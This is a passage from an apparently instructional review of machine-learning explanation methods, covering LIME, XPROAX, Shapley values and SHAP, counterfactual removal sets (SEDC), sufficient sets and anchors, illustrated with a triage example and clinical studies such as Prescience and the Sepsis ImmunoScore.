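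The complete lack of change under output noise is hard to interpret. The strongest noise had a variance of 1, although probabilities only range from 0 to 1, and each explanation used just 200 copies. Adding separate noise of that size to each copy should have changed at least some rankings, whereas adding the same amount to every copy would have changed little. The experiments support the view that an explanation may change because the classifier's behaviour changed, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. But they did not include rerunning LIME on an unchanged text with new random deletions, so they don't show how much its explanations vary because of its own sampling.

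### Sampling sentences that people might write

In *XPROAX*, Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021) fitted the surrogate to generated sentences to avoid the fragments that random deletion leaves. Their method uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses a text into a list of numbers and can turn such a list back into text. They chose a type that gives similar texts similar lists.

To explain a review, XPROAX finds the nearest real reviews that the classifier puts in the opposite class. It blends the lists of numbers that represent them with each other and then with the list for the original review, and turns the blends into new sentences. It repeats this with the closest opposite-class sentences it has found, and keeps the nearest sentences from both classes. It then fits a weighted linear surrogate to these sentences, much as LIME does.

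The new sentences contain words that the original lacks, so the surrogate also has coefficients for those words. In one example, a random forest classified "fries are n't worth coming back" as positive. LIME and XPROAX both identified "worth" as the main reason. XPROAX also showed that "not" would count strongly towards the negative class, and replacing "n't" with "not" did reverse the decision. The forest handled the negation correctly when it was spelled "not" but not when it was spelled "n't". LIME could not have revealed this, because it only deletes words.

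Cai and colleagues also compared the two methods on pairs of similar phrases. The neural network classifying them was almost completely confident in every prediction. Positive coefficients here support the class the network chose.

| Phrase | Predicted class | LIME | XPROAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| great food | positive | great 0.70, food −0.24 | great 0.69, food 0.05 |
| great pizza | positive | great 0.73, pizza −0.27 | great 0.70, pizza 0.01 |
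| horrible food | negative | horrible 0.04, food −0.02 | horrible 0.45, food 0.02 |
| bad food | negative | bad 0.04, food −0.02 | bad 0.43, food 0.02 |

XPROAX's coefficients look more sensible, and Cai and colleagues suggest that LIME did badly because a two-word phrase has too few variations. But the network may instead classify almost any phrase without praise as negative. Deleting "horrible" would then barely change its score, and a coefficient near zero would correctly describe that effect. The network's scores for "food" alone and for an empty text would show which account is right.

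In a larger test, Cai and colleagues edited reviews according to each explanation and measured how far the classifier's confidence in its original answer fell. On restaurant reviews classified by a random forest, it fell by 0.74 with XPROAX and 0.36 with LIME. XPROAX also produced larger drops in the other three combinations of classifier and data. They acknowledge that XPROAX had an advantage, because it could insert opposing words from its generated sentences, while LIME could only suggest words from the review. The drop per edit was closer, at 0.42 for XPROAX and 0.30 for LIME. On the same reviews with a neural network, the drop per edit was slightly larger for LIME, at 0.35 compared with 0.30 for XPROAX.

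The 2023 successor study was less favourable to the generator. Cai and colleagues built 200 sets of five similar phrases, such as "great soup" and "the soup is great", and compared the coefficients within each set. On a scale where 1 means the coefficients keep the same proportions, LIME scored 0.82. XPROA, the updated version with the autoencoder, scored 0.78 because its more varied sentences made the coefficients less consistent. XPROB, which edits real texts word by word, scored 0.89.

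XPROA's surrogate generally fitted its sentences better than LIME's fitted its fragments. But each method supplied its own test material, so some of the difference may come from XPROA's sentences being easier to fit. XPROA's use of words from outside the text exposed another accidental association from training. For the review "the desserts were very bland", XPROA listed "sausage" as evidence for the negative class. The word was rare in the training data and occurred more than four times as often in negative reviews as in positive ones.

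When Cai and colleagues replaced XPROA's autoencoder with another common type, the average drop in confidence on product reviews shrank from 0.57 to 0.33. The substitute produced unrelated sentences, such as "where is jamie lee s a?" as a variation on "stay the hell away from this book". XPROB avoids this risk and took about one second per explanation, compared with 4 to 17 seconds for XPROA and about a tenth of a second or less for LIME. However, its sentences are less natural, and include "love very poor story" as a variation on "i love this story".

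## Shapley values and their use on patient data

If we remove the words of a message one at a time, the drops in score add up to the total drop, but each word's drop depends on the order of removal. The *Shapley value* of a feature is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the features could be added. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. In an explanation, the features take the place of the members, and the amount divided is the difference between the score with every feature present and the score with every feature removed.

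### The triage message in six orders

The words "chest", "pain" and "sweating" can be added to a message in six orders. Each row of the table starts from an empty message, which scores 0.1, and shows how much the score rises when each word is added.

| Order of arrival | chest | pain | sweating |
|---|---|---|---|
| chest, pain, sweating | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| chest, sweating, pain | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
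| pain, chest, sweating | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| pain, sweating, chest | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| sweating, chest, pain | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| sweating, pain, chest | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The averages add up to 0.8, the difference between the full message (0.9) and the empty one (0.1). The interaction of 0.4 appears when the later of "chest" and "pain" is added. Each word is the later one in three of the six orders, so each gets half of the interaction, or 0.2, plus the amount it adds on its own.

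The effect of adding a feature depends on which features are already there but not on the order in which they came. The general formula therefore goes through sets of features instead of orders:

φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here φ(i) is the Shapley value of feature *i*, *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*. The number of features in S is *s*, and v(S) is the score when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. For "chest", the empty set and the set of both other words each have a weight of 1/3, while "pain" alone and "sweating" alone each have 1/6:

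1/3 · 0.1 + 1/6 · 0.5 + 1/6 · 0.1 + 1/3 · 0.5 = 0.3

When all eight versions of the message counted equally, the three coefficients of LIME's surrogate equaled the Shapley values. They matched only because the triage formula has no interaction among three words. If the 0.4 appeared only when all three words were present, the equally weighted surrogate would have a coefficient of 0.1 for each word, and these would add up to 0.3 instead of 0.4. Each word's Shapley value would be a third of the 0.4.

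### What the axioms require

The case for averaging over orders is Shapley's proof that only his values satisfy all four of the following axioms. *Efficiency* requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score. Removing one word at a time violates this, since the drops for the triage message add up to 1.2. *Symmetry* requires equal attributions for two features that have the same effect whatever other features are present. *Null effects* requires an attribution of zero for a feature that never changes the score. *Linearity* requires that if a model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

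These four axioms are enough to divide up the triage score without listing any orders. By linearity, each term of the formula can be explained separately. The single-word terms give 0.1 to "chest", 0.2 to "pain" and 0.1 to "sweating". In the term 0.4·chest·pain, "sweating" has no effect, so it gets nothing. "Chest" and "pain" play identical roles and their shares must add up to 0.4, so each gets 0.2. This equal split follows from the axioms, not from anything inside the classifier. Someone who rejected symmetry could divide the 0.4 differently and still describe the classifier correctly.

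Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and derived the same values from fewer properties. Under one of these, *consistency*, if a hospital updates its model so that blood pressure has at least as large an effect as before in every combination of features, the attribution to blood pressure must not fall. They proved that any other method that explains a score as a sum of contributions violates either consistency or the requirement that the sum match the score. For example, LIME's equally weighted surrogate gave the full triage message a score of 0.8 instead of 0.9.

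The proof takes v(S) as given, so it applies to every way of replacing absent features. Two programs can each return the unique Shapley values for their own v(S) and still give different values for the same patient, because they use different baselines. Whether the null effects axiom guarantees an unused feature zero attribution also depends on the replacement method. Under conditional replacement, knowing the value of an unused feature can change v(S), which is why seven features that the diabetes model ignored received non-zero attributions.

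### Computing the values

The formula requires a score for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n features, or more than a million scores for 20 laboratory values. If a program fills in the removed values from 100 other patients and averages the results, it must run the model more than 100 million times to explain one prediction.

The oldest shortcut is to draw orders at random and average the results, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did. A single random order gives "chest" either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average of 100 orders typically misses the true value of 0.3 by about 0.02, and reducing the error to 0.002 takes 10,000 orders. In Lundberg and Lee's version, the program samples separately for each feature, so the estimates may not add up exactly to the right total.

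*KernelSHAP* instead runs LIME's regression with a different kernel. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the surrogate's coefficients equal the Shapley values:

weight = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

where *s* is the number of features present and C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* features from *n*. The weight is infinite for the full input and the empty one, so the surrogate has to match the classifier exactly on both. For the triage message, the other six versions each have a weight of 1/3, and the fit returns a constant of 0.1 and coefficients of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1.

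LIME's kernel gives more weight to copies close to the original, whereas KernelSHAP's gives more weight to inputs with nearly all or nearly none of the features present. With 15 features, an input with one feature present or one missing gets 1,716 times the weight of an input with seven or eight present. Much of that difference offsets the larger number of inputs with about half the features, since there are 6,435 ways to choose seven features and only 15 ways to choose one. In practice, KernelSHAP scores only a sample of the inputs. Each run of the classifier helps to estimate all the coefficients, and Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs than sampling feature orders for similar accuracy.

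*TreeSHAP* works only for decision trees and collections of them, and it needs the trees themselves as well as their scores. Because Shapley values are linear, it can explain each tree separately and add up the results. A tree sends a patient through a series of questions to an end point with a fixed output. If the tree is six questions deep, at most six features decide whether a patient reaches a given end point, so only 2⁶ = 64 combinations of present and absent features matter there, even if the record has thousands of features. TreeSHAP uses this to avoid going through every set of features. At a question about an absent feature, the original version follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. An *interventional* version fills in values from other patients' records instead.

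| Method | Models | When the result is exact | How it treats absent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling orders | Any | Only in the limit of many samples | As independent of the features present |
| KernelSHAP | Any | When it scores all 2ⁿ inputs | As independent of the features present |
| TreeSHAP, original | Decision trees | Always, given its branch weights | By averaging over branches |
| TreeSHAP, interventional | Decision trees | Always, given the chosen reference patients | As independent of the features present |

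"Exact" in the table refers to the arithmetic. TreeSHAP has no sampling error, but its values still depend on the assumption in the last column. KernelSHAP can save more time by using one average record in place of many real ones, but this is correct only if the model is linear. For a linear model, though, the calculation reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the average, as in the heart-rate example. *Deep SHAP*, a version for neural networks, computes Shapley values for small parts of the network and combines them with a linear rule, so it is fast but approximate.

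Shapley values still take a lot of computation for long inputs. In *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025) predicted deaths in intensive care from 48 hours of measurements, with 76 values per hour, and from clinical notes of up to 8,192 word fragments. They considered SHAP too computationally demanding for sequences of that length and used a method based on gradients. The last step of their system adds one term for the measurements and one for the notes, so they could calculate how much each contributed to a patient's risk without approximation.

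### Reading a waterfall plot

A *waterfall plot* shows the Shapley values for one patient as a staircase of horizontal bars, starting at the *base value*, the model's average output over the reference patients. Each bar extends to the right if its feature raised the output and to the left if it lowered it, and the last bar ends at the model's output for that patient. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a web calculator that draws such a plot. A doctor enters nine values for a patient with type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease, and the calculator returns the probability of coronary heart disease with a bar for each value.

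Software usually sorts the bars by length, with the longest at the top and the base value at the bottom. For the triage message, the plot starts at 0.1, rises to 0.2 with "sweating", to 0.5 with "chest" and to 0.9 with "pain". Only the first and last of these values are outputs of the model, because each bar is an average over all orders of adding the words. A message with only "sweating" and "chest" scores 0.3, although the plot reaches the threshold of 0.5 after those two words.

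Many medical plots use a *log-odds* scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% risk has odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are easier to split into a sum than probabilities because they can take any value, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. When bars add up in log-odds, their effects on the odds multiply.

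The Prescience system, for example, predicts *hypoxaemia*, or low blood oxygen, during surgery. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) show its explanation for one patient as a series of factors, including tidal volume, the amount of gas in each breath.

| Feature | Multiplies the odds by | Bar in log-odds |
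|---|---|---|
| Normal pulse | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| Low tidal volume | 1.4 | +0.34 |
| High body mass index | 1.9 | +0.64 |
| All other features | 1.2 | +0.18 |
| Combined | 2.4 | +0.87 |

This patient's odds of hypoxaemia were 2.4 times the typical odds. The patient's probability of hypoxaemia depends on the typical risk: if that is 1%, the patient's risk is about 2.4%, but if it is 20%, the patient's risk is 37.5%. A reader who sees only the bars cannot tell these cases apart, so the plot needs to show the base value and preferably the final probability.

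The choice of scale also affects how credit is divided among the words. If the triage scores are probabilities, explaining the same prediction in log-odds gives 1.60 for "chest", 2.09 for "pain" and 0.70 for "sweating". The share of "sweating" rises from an eighth to about a sixth, because going from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the odds, while going from 0.3 to 0.4 raises them by about half.

### Prescience in simulated operations

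A pulse oximeter shows an anaesthetist how much oxygen a patient's blood carries, but it can't show a drop before it begins. Lundberg and colleagues built Prescience to warn anaesthetists before hypoxaemia occurs. They defined hypoxaemia as an oxygen saturation of 92% or less and collected records of 53,126 operations at two hospitals between 2012 and 2014. One model estimates before an operation whether hypoxaemia will occur at any time during it. A second model, trained on about eight million time points, estimates during the operation whether hypoxaemia will occur in the next five minutes.

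Both models use gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The second model has 1,242 trees and 3,905 features, because it takes in each monitor signal as several averages over different time spans. Bars for thousands of features would be useless in an operating theatre, so the explanation treats all features from one signal as a single feature. The program represents absent features with values from 20 records that summarize the whole data set, and it produced stable explanations in less than five seconds.

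Lundberg and colleagues checked these explanations by replacing one signal at a time with values from other patients and measuring the change in the model's output. These changes correlated closely with the explanations, with an R² of 0.92 for exhaled carbon dioxide and 0.81 for the concentration of inhaled oxygen (an R² of 1 is perfect agreement). Both calculations replace missing values from the same data, so this comparison checks the computation but could not reveal a problem with the replacement itself.

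The anaesthetist saw the estimated risk of hypoxaemia, with purple bars for features that raised it and green bars for those that lowered it. In one recorded operation, the estimate suddenly rose, and the longest new bar was for tidal volume, which had just fallen. The patient's oxygen saturation then dropped below the limit. The estimate alone would have alerted the anaesthetist, but the bar also showed which reading to check.

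Lundberg and colleagues tested the system by replaying recorded operations to five anaesthetists on a web page. The anaesthetists used a slider to rate the patient's risk relative to normal for 198 cases before surgery and 523 moments during it. They had Prescience's help on about half of the cases and only the patient's data on the rest. Three had help on one half and two on the other, so nobody judged the same case twice.

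The results are areas under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with hypoxaemia received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1.

| | Before surgery | Next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthetists with Prescience | 0.76 | 0.78 |
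| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The improvement with Prescience is large and very unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of cases. But the significance tests resampled cases, not anaesthetists, so they don't show how much anaesthetists other than these five would improve.

The design also does not isolate the effect of the explanation, because no anaesthetist received the risk estimate without the bars. The estimate could account for the entire gain, since an anaesthetist who ignored the bars and copied Prescience's estimate would have done better than the assisted anaesthetists did. Lundberg and colleagues observe that when the anaesthetists departed from the system's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. If the bars had helped them recognize many of the system's mistakes, the assisted anaesthetists should have outperformed the system alone. The bars may still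 have persuaded them to follow a good estimate more closely, but showing that would have required a third condition with the estimate and no bars.

Lundberg and colleagues also estimated that if anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of hypoxaemic events, Prescience would raise this to 30%, or about 2.4 million more events a year in the United States. The 15% is an assumption, and the estimate applies results from replayed records to live surgery. They added that many of these events may be preventable, because about 20% of the prediction comes from drugs and settings under the anaesthetist's control. That inference treats a contribution to the score as a cause of the patient's condition. *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2018), the journal version, claims only that many events "may benefit from early intervention".

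Before the test, four anaesthetists had listed the factors they considered most important. Their list largely agreed with Prescience's average attributions. However, lung disease and asthma, which ranked second and fourth on their list for the period before surgery, were poorly recorded in the hospital data and did not appear among the model's important features. The bars for a patient with asthma could therefore explain the score accurately and still omit a condition that anaesthetists consider important.

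### At other hospitals

The operations used to test Prescience came from the same two hospitals as its training data. Baek, Park and colleagues (2026) point out this limitation in *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning*. They trained four kinds of model on children's operations at a hospital in Seoul and tested them there and on 134 operations at a hospital in Daejeon. Gradient boosting, the type of model that Prescience uses, was the best of the four in Seoul, with an AUC of 0.86, and the worst in Daejeon, with 0.79. Its Shapley values would have added up to its output just as precisely in Daejeon, even though it predicted hypoxemia less well there.

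A model's explanations can also change when it is used at a new hospital. *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Prediction of Post-TIPS Outcomes*, a review of models for patients with a liver shunt, warns that the ranking of features may change after recalibration or a move to another population. If the reference patients come from the new hospital, the base value and every bar can shift even though the model is the same. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* cautions that retraining a model may shift credit between two strongly correlated measurements.

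The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has been tested more widely. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized it in 2024. A clinician orders it like a laboratory test, and a random forest computes the risk from up to 22 measurements, such as blood pressure, white blood cell count and two proteins that indicate infection or inflammation. The results show which of four risk categories the patient is in and which clinical or laboratory data contributed most to the score. Its developers measure feature importance with interventional SHAP values.

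In *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026) tested the unchanged model at seven American hospitals, on 6,027 patients whose data had not been used to train it. Its AUC for sepsis within 24 hours was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for SOFA, a standard score of organ failure, and 0.70 for procalcitonin, the better of the two blood proteins. SOFA is part of the study's definition of sepsis, which should have favoured it. The model's AUC at individual hospitals ranged from 0.71 to 0.84.

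The patients were new to the model, but the test was not independent, because Prenosis, which developed the system, ran the collection of blood samples and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. Watson and colleagues computed the scores afterwards from stored samples and records, so the study measured the accuracy of the risk estimates, not clinicians' use of the list of influential measurements.

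## Sets of features that settle the decision

Attributions divide a score among the features, but people affected by a classifier often ask about the decision. For example, a publisher whose web page has lost its advertisements wants to know why the system blocked it. Martens and Provost answer with a set of words. If the page had contained none of them, the system would not have blocked it. Researchers call this a *counterfactual explanation* because it describes a changed input that would have led to a different decision.

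### Which words to delete

For a document D, let C(D) be the class that the classifier assigns, and let D \ E be the document without any of the words in a set E. Martens and Provost's definition makes E a *minimal removal set* if it meets three conditions:

- Every word in E occurs in D.
- C(D \ E) ≠ C(D), so removing all of E changes the class.
- C(D \ E′) = C(D) for every smaller set E′ inside E, so removing only part of E doesn't change the class.

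In the triage message with "chest", "pain" and "sweating", removing either "chest" or "pain" takes the score below the threshold of 0.5, so {chest} and {pain} are minimal removal sets. Removing "chest" and "sweating" together also changes the decision, but {chest, sweating} isn't minimal because removing "chest" alone is enough.

The definition suits decisions that need evidence, such as flagging a page as adult content. Pages usually go unflagged because they contain none of the many word combinations that would trigger the flag, and deleting words from a page doesn't show which combinations are missing. Martens and Provost treat explaining why a page was not flagged as a different problem.

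### How SEDC searches

Trying every combination of words is only practical for very short texts. A document with 500 distinct words has more than 255 billion combinations of five. Martens and Provost's algorithm, SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification), tries the most promising combinations first:

1. It removes each word on its own and records the new class and score. Any word whose removal changes the class is a removal set.
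2. Among the combinations that have not changed the class, it picks the one that lowered the score most and tries adding each of the remaining words to it.
3. It skips any combination that contains a removal set it has already found, because such a combination can't be minimal.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, by default up to 30 times.

Suppose the clinic lowers its threshold to 0.35. Removing "pain" leaves a score of 0.3, so SEDC records {pain} as a removal set. Removing "chest" leaves 0.4 and removing "sweating" leaves 0.8, so both versions are still classified as urgent. SEDC continues from "chest", which lowered the score more than "sweating" did. It skips {chest, pain}, which contains {pain}, and tries {chest, sweating}. This leaves only "pain" and a score of 0.3, so SEDC records {chest, sweating} as a second removal set.

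For a linear model, the first set that SEDC finds is also one of the smallest. Each word contributes a fixed amount to the score, so SEDC removes words in order of their contributions, largest first. If the class changes only after *k* words are removed, then removing the *k* − 1 words with the largest contributions was not enough, and no other *k* − 1 words can add up to more. The proof requires that removing one word leaves the values of the others unchanged, so it may fail if the software rescales the remaining word counts after each deletion.

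With a nonlinear model, SEDC can miss a smaller set than the one it returns. If two words duplicate each other, removing only one has no effect, and the search may try removing several weak words before it tries the pair. To see how often this matters, Martens and Provost added a second search that tried to replace up to five words in a removal set with fewer words from the rest of the document. It shortened less than 1% of the sets, by one word each, and took up to two hours per set. They had to limit this search to 5,000 combinations, so it may also have missed smaller sets.

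### The study of adult web pages

Martens and Provost tested SEDC on 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. Half of the pages had adult content. They trained two *support vector machines*, a type of classifier that places a boundary between two classes. The linear one classified 96.2% of the test pages correctly, and the nonlinear one 93.3%.

They first tried to explain the models as a whole. A decision tree trained to imitate one of them needed 327 nodes and agreed with it on only 87% of pages. For the linear model, they listed the words with the largest weights and checked how long the list had to be to contain a full removal set for a given page. The list had to exceed 2,000 words to contain one for half of 100 pages classified as adult. The word "porn" was not among the top 700. The removal sets for the 100 pages contained 810 different words, some of them Spanish.

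Sets for single pages were much shorter. The table gives the results for sets of at most 30 words:

| Model | Pages explained | Average size of the smallest set | Average time to the first set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 84% | 15.1 words | 3 seconds |
| Nonlinear | 82% | 11.1 words | 169 seconds |

The nonlinear model took longer because each run was slower, not because the search tried more combinations. These times come from a desktop computer of the period, so they are more useful for comparing the models than for judging what speeds are possible now.

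SEDC did better on the linear model's mistakes. It explained 90.3% of the pages that the model had wrongly classified as adult, using 9.2 words on average, compared with 76.0% and 15.3 words for the pages correctly classified as adult. For one harmless page, removing "searches" and "airline" was enough to change the classification. Pages without adult content probably contain less evidence for the adult class, so fewer deletions bring them below the threshold. SEDC's better performance on mistakes is useful because people are more likely to ask about decisions that look wrong.

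Some pages had no short removal set, for one of two reasons. On one page, many words each added a little to the score, and the class didn't change until about 40 of them were removed. Another page had so many strong words that it stayed above the threshold after more than a dozen deletions. The clearest cases of adult content can therefore be the hardest to explain this way. For such pages, Martens and Provost suggest showing the best incomplete set found so far.

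Most pages had many removal sets. SEDC stopped searching once it had at least ten, and by then it had found an average of 25 per page for the linear model. A reader who sees only one set can't conclude that the other words were unimportant. Martens and Provost measured the sets' size and how long they took to find, but acknowledge that they did not rigorously study how much insight the sets give people.

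### Words that are enough on their own

A *minimal sufficient set* is a set of features that preserves the decision when all others are removed, and that contains no smaller set that does so. To search for such sets in a text, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, repeatedly remove the word whose loss lowers the classifier's score least, until none are left. They then restore the words in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold for the decision.

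With the triage message and a threshold of 0.35, the search removes "sweating" first, then "chest", then "pain". It restores "pain", which gives 0.3, and then "chest", which gives 0.8 and completes the set {chest, pain}. The search then looks for another set among the unused words. Only "sweating" is left, and its score of 0.2 isn't sufficient, so the search stops. It doesn't return {pain, sweating}, which scores 0.4, because it returns only sets that share no words. Carter and colleagues chose this restriction to keep the search manageable and to limit the number of sets a person has to read. They prove that removing all the words in the sets the search finds reverses the decision.

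Carter and colleagues tested their method on a neural network that predicted how highly reviewers had rated a beer's aroma. They compared the words their method selected with the same number of top-ranked words from LIME and other attribution methods. The top-ranked words alone often failed to produce the same decision, and the attribution methods needed noticeably more words to reach it. Carter and colleagues' method had an advantage on this measure because it searches directly for sufficient sets.

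A human annotator had also marked the sentences about aroma in some of the reviews. Those sentences were often not enough for the network to reach the same decision, so an explanation could look right to the annotator and still be wrong about the network. Carter and colleagues also tested a second neural network of a different type. It performed similarly, but the sets that were sufficient for one network were usually not sufficient for the other. Some of the second network's sets consisted of general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice", which may refer to the beer's taste or look.

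Carter and colleagues argue that removal methods can find odd deletions that happen to disrupt the model's prediction and are hard to interpret. But sufficient sets have a similar problem, because they depend on how the model responds to a text with nearly everything missing. For Feng and colleagues' reading model, the single word "did" was a sufficient set, but no reader would accept it as a reason for the prediction.

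### Anchors and logical guarantees

A set can also be sufficient in a stronger sense if the decision survives many different changes to the other features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had devised LIME, introduced *anchors* on this principle in 2018. An anchor is a rule such as "the message contains 'chest' and 'pain'". To test it, the software generates random variants of the message that all satisfy the rule and counts how many get the original decision. This share is the rule's *precision*:

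precision(A) = P(C(z) = C(x) | z satisfies A)

where x is the original input and z a random variant of it. The search adds conditions until the precision reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. As it estimates the precision from a sample, it gives a statistical guarantee: with a stated confidence, the true precision is at least that level.

Suppose the threshold is 0.35 and each word outside the rule has a 50% chance of staying in the message. Messages with "pain" are urgent only if they also contain "chest" or "sweating", so the rule "contains 'pain'" has a precision of 75%. Adding either word to the rule raises its precision to 100%. If each word outside the rule had an 80% chance of staying instead, "pain" alone would reach 96% and qualify as an anchor at the 95% level. The guarantee therefore applies only to the kind of variants the software generates.

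Software for anchors can replace words with a mask or use a language model to fill the gaps. In *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) report that the language model made the method ten times slower without significantly improving the explanations, and that many of the resulting sentences still made no sense.

*Logic-based explanations* require 100% precision, meaning that the decision must stay the same for every possible combination of values of the other features. Sampling cannot establish this for a large model, so a program has to translate the classifier into logical or arithmetic constraints and use a *solver*, which either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. The program starts with every feature fixed at its actual value and releases them one at a time. If the solver finds values of the released features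 that change the decision, the program again fixes the feature it released last.

For the triage message at a threshold of 0.5, the program can release "sweating", because a message with "chest" and "pain" scores at least 0.8. It must keep both of those words, because "pain" alone scores 0.3 and "chest" alone scores 0.2, so the explanation is {chest, pain}. Here the guarantee covers all eight possible messages. To prove it, the program needs access to the model itself, not just its scores, and the proof becomes harder as the model grows. The guarantee also covers inputs that could never occur, such as impossible combinations of laboratory values, so the explanation may include extra features just to rule them out.

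### How the two kinds of set fit together

The clinic's threshold has no effect on the triage message's score or its Shapley values, but it determines which sets settle the decision:

| Threshold | Minimal removal sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | {chest}, {pain}, {sweating} | {chest, pain, sweating} |
| 0.5 | {chest}, {pain} | {chest, pain} |
| 0.35 | {pain}, {chest, sweating} | {chest, pain}, {pain, sweating} |
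| 0.25 | {chest, pain}, {pain, sweating} | {pain}, {chest, sweating} |

In every row, each removal set shares at least one word with each sufficient set. The message stays urgent as long as one sufficient set is intact, and it stops being urgent once every sufficient set has lost a word. A minimal removal set therefore contains at least one word from every minimal sufficient set and no unnecessary words. The same relationship holds with the two kinds of set swapped, and mathematicians call it a *duality*. At 0.35, "pain" belongs to both sufficient sets, so removing it is enough. If "pain" stays, both "chest" and "sweating" have to be removed, because each belongs to a different sufficient set.

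The duality helps explain why some web pages had no short removal set. Suppose a page contains ten separate pairs of words, and any one pair is enough to have it classified as adult. A removal set must then contain one word from each pair, so it has ten words, and there are 1,024 such sets. With this much redundant evidence, a sufficient set is much shorter, at only two words.

The argument assumes that adding a word never turns an urgent message into one that isn't urgent. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* contains an artificial classifier that violates this assumption. It gives a positive decision if an input has only feature A, only feature B, or all of A, B and C, and a negative decision otherwise. For an input with all three features, removing C alone changes the decision. But {A} is sufficient in Carter and colleagues' sense, and it shares no features with {C}. The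 duality fails because A is enough only if B is absent.

The logical definition avoids this problem. Fixing A doesn't guarantee a positive decision, because the decision is negative when A and B are present but C is absent. If B and C are each present half the time, the rule "has A" has a precision of 50%. Only {A, B, C} guarantees a positive decision, and it shares a feature with each of the removal sets {A}, {B} and {C}.

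### Attributions for scores and for decisions

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that attributions are poorly suited to explaining decisions. One of their examples has three yes-or-no features, all present, and the formula

score = A + B + 10·A·C + 10·B·C

with a positive decision if the score is 1 or more. The score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. But C never affects the decision. It adds to the score only if A or B is present, and then the score has already reached the threshold. The only minimal removal set is {A, B}. A reader who took the largest attribution as the main reason for the decision would pick the one feature that has nothing to do with it.

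Calculating Shapley values for the decision itself, by counting a positive decision as 1 and a negative one as 0, correctly excludes C but doesn't show whether the decision requires both A and B or just one of them. In this example, A and B each get 0.5 and C gets 0. A classifier that requires both A and B gets the same values, even though removing either feature would change its decision. In this example, someone would have to remove both.

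The triage classifier has the same problem. The Shapley values for the decision are 2/3 for "pain" and 1/6 for each of the other words, whether the threshold is 0.35 or 0.25, but removing "pain" changes the decision only at 0.35. A Shapley value of zero can also mislead. In the artificial classifier that breaks the duality, feature C has a value of 0 for the decision because its positive and negative effects cancel out, but removing it alone reverses the decision.

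Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same pattern in data from Lending Club, a company that arranged loans between individuals. They took 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest and trained a logistic regression on 70% of them to predict defaults from 12 features. A simulated lender then rejected applicants with a predicted risk above 23%. The researchers removed a feature by replacing its value with the average.

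For one rejected applicant, they considered only the loan amount and the annual income, which an applicant might be able to change. Replacing either one with the average led to approval, so there were two removal sets with one feature each. They then made the lender stricter by lowering the limit by 2.5 percentage points. Approval now required replacing both features, so there was one removal set with two features. The SHAP values for the decision were 0.5 for each feature in both situations. An applicant who saw only these values would not know whether asking for a smaller loan would be enough.

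Removal sets depend on the baseline just as attributions do. In a second analysis, Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced each value with the one expected from the applicant's other features. The loan amount then disappeared from the explanations of all four rejected loans, and a low income became the main reason. They conclude that applicants with similar characteristics ask for similar amounts. But all the loans had the same interest rate and length, so the monthly instalment, which is also a feature, almost exactly determines the amount. This is probably why the expected amounts were within $123 of the real ones. The first analysis has the opposite flaw, because it combined an average loan amount with the instalment for a much larger loan.

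A removal set may also contain a feature that nobody can change. A system might warn a man about his risk of a heart attack and explain that it would not have warned him if he were a woman. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore let the user assign a cost to each feature, and their version of SEDC looks first for the sets that lower the score most per unit of cost. If the user gave sex an infinite cost, the search would consider only the other features, such as daily habits.

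In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set in the logical sense. They prove that for some classifiers, Shapley values give an irrelevant feature more importance than a relevant one.

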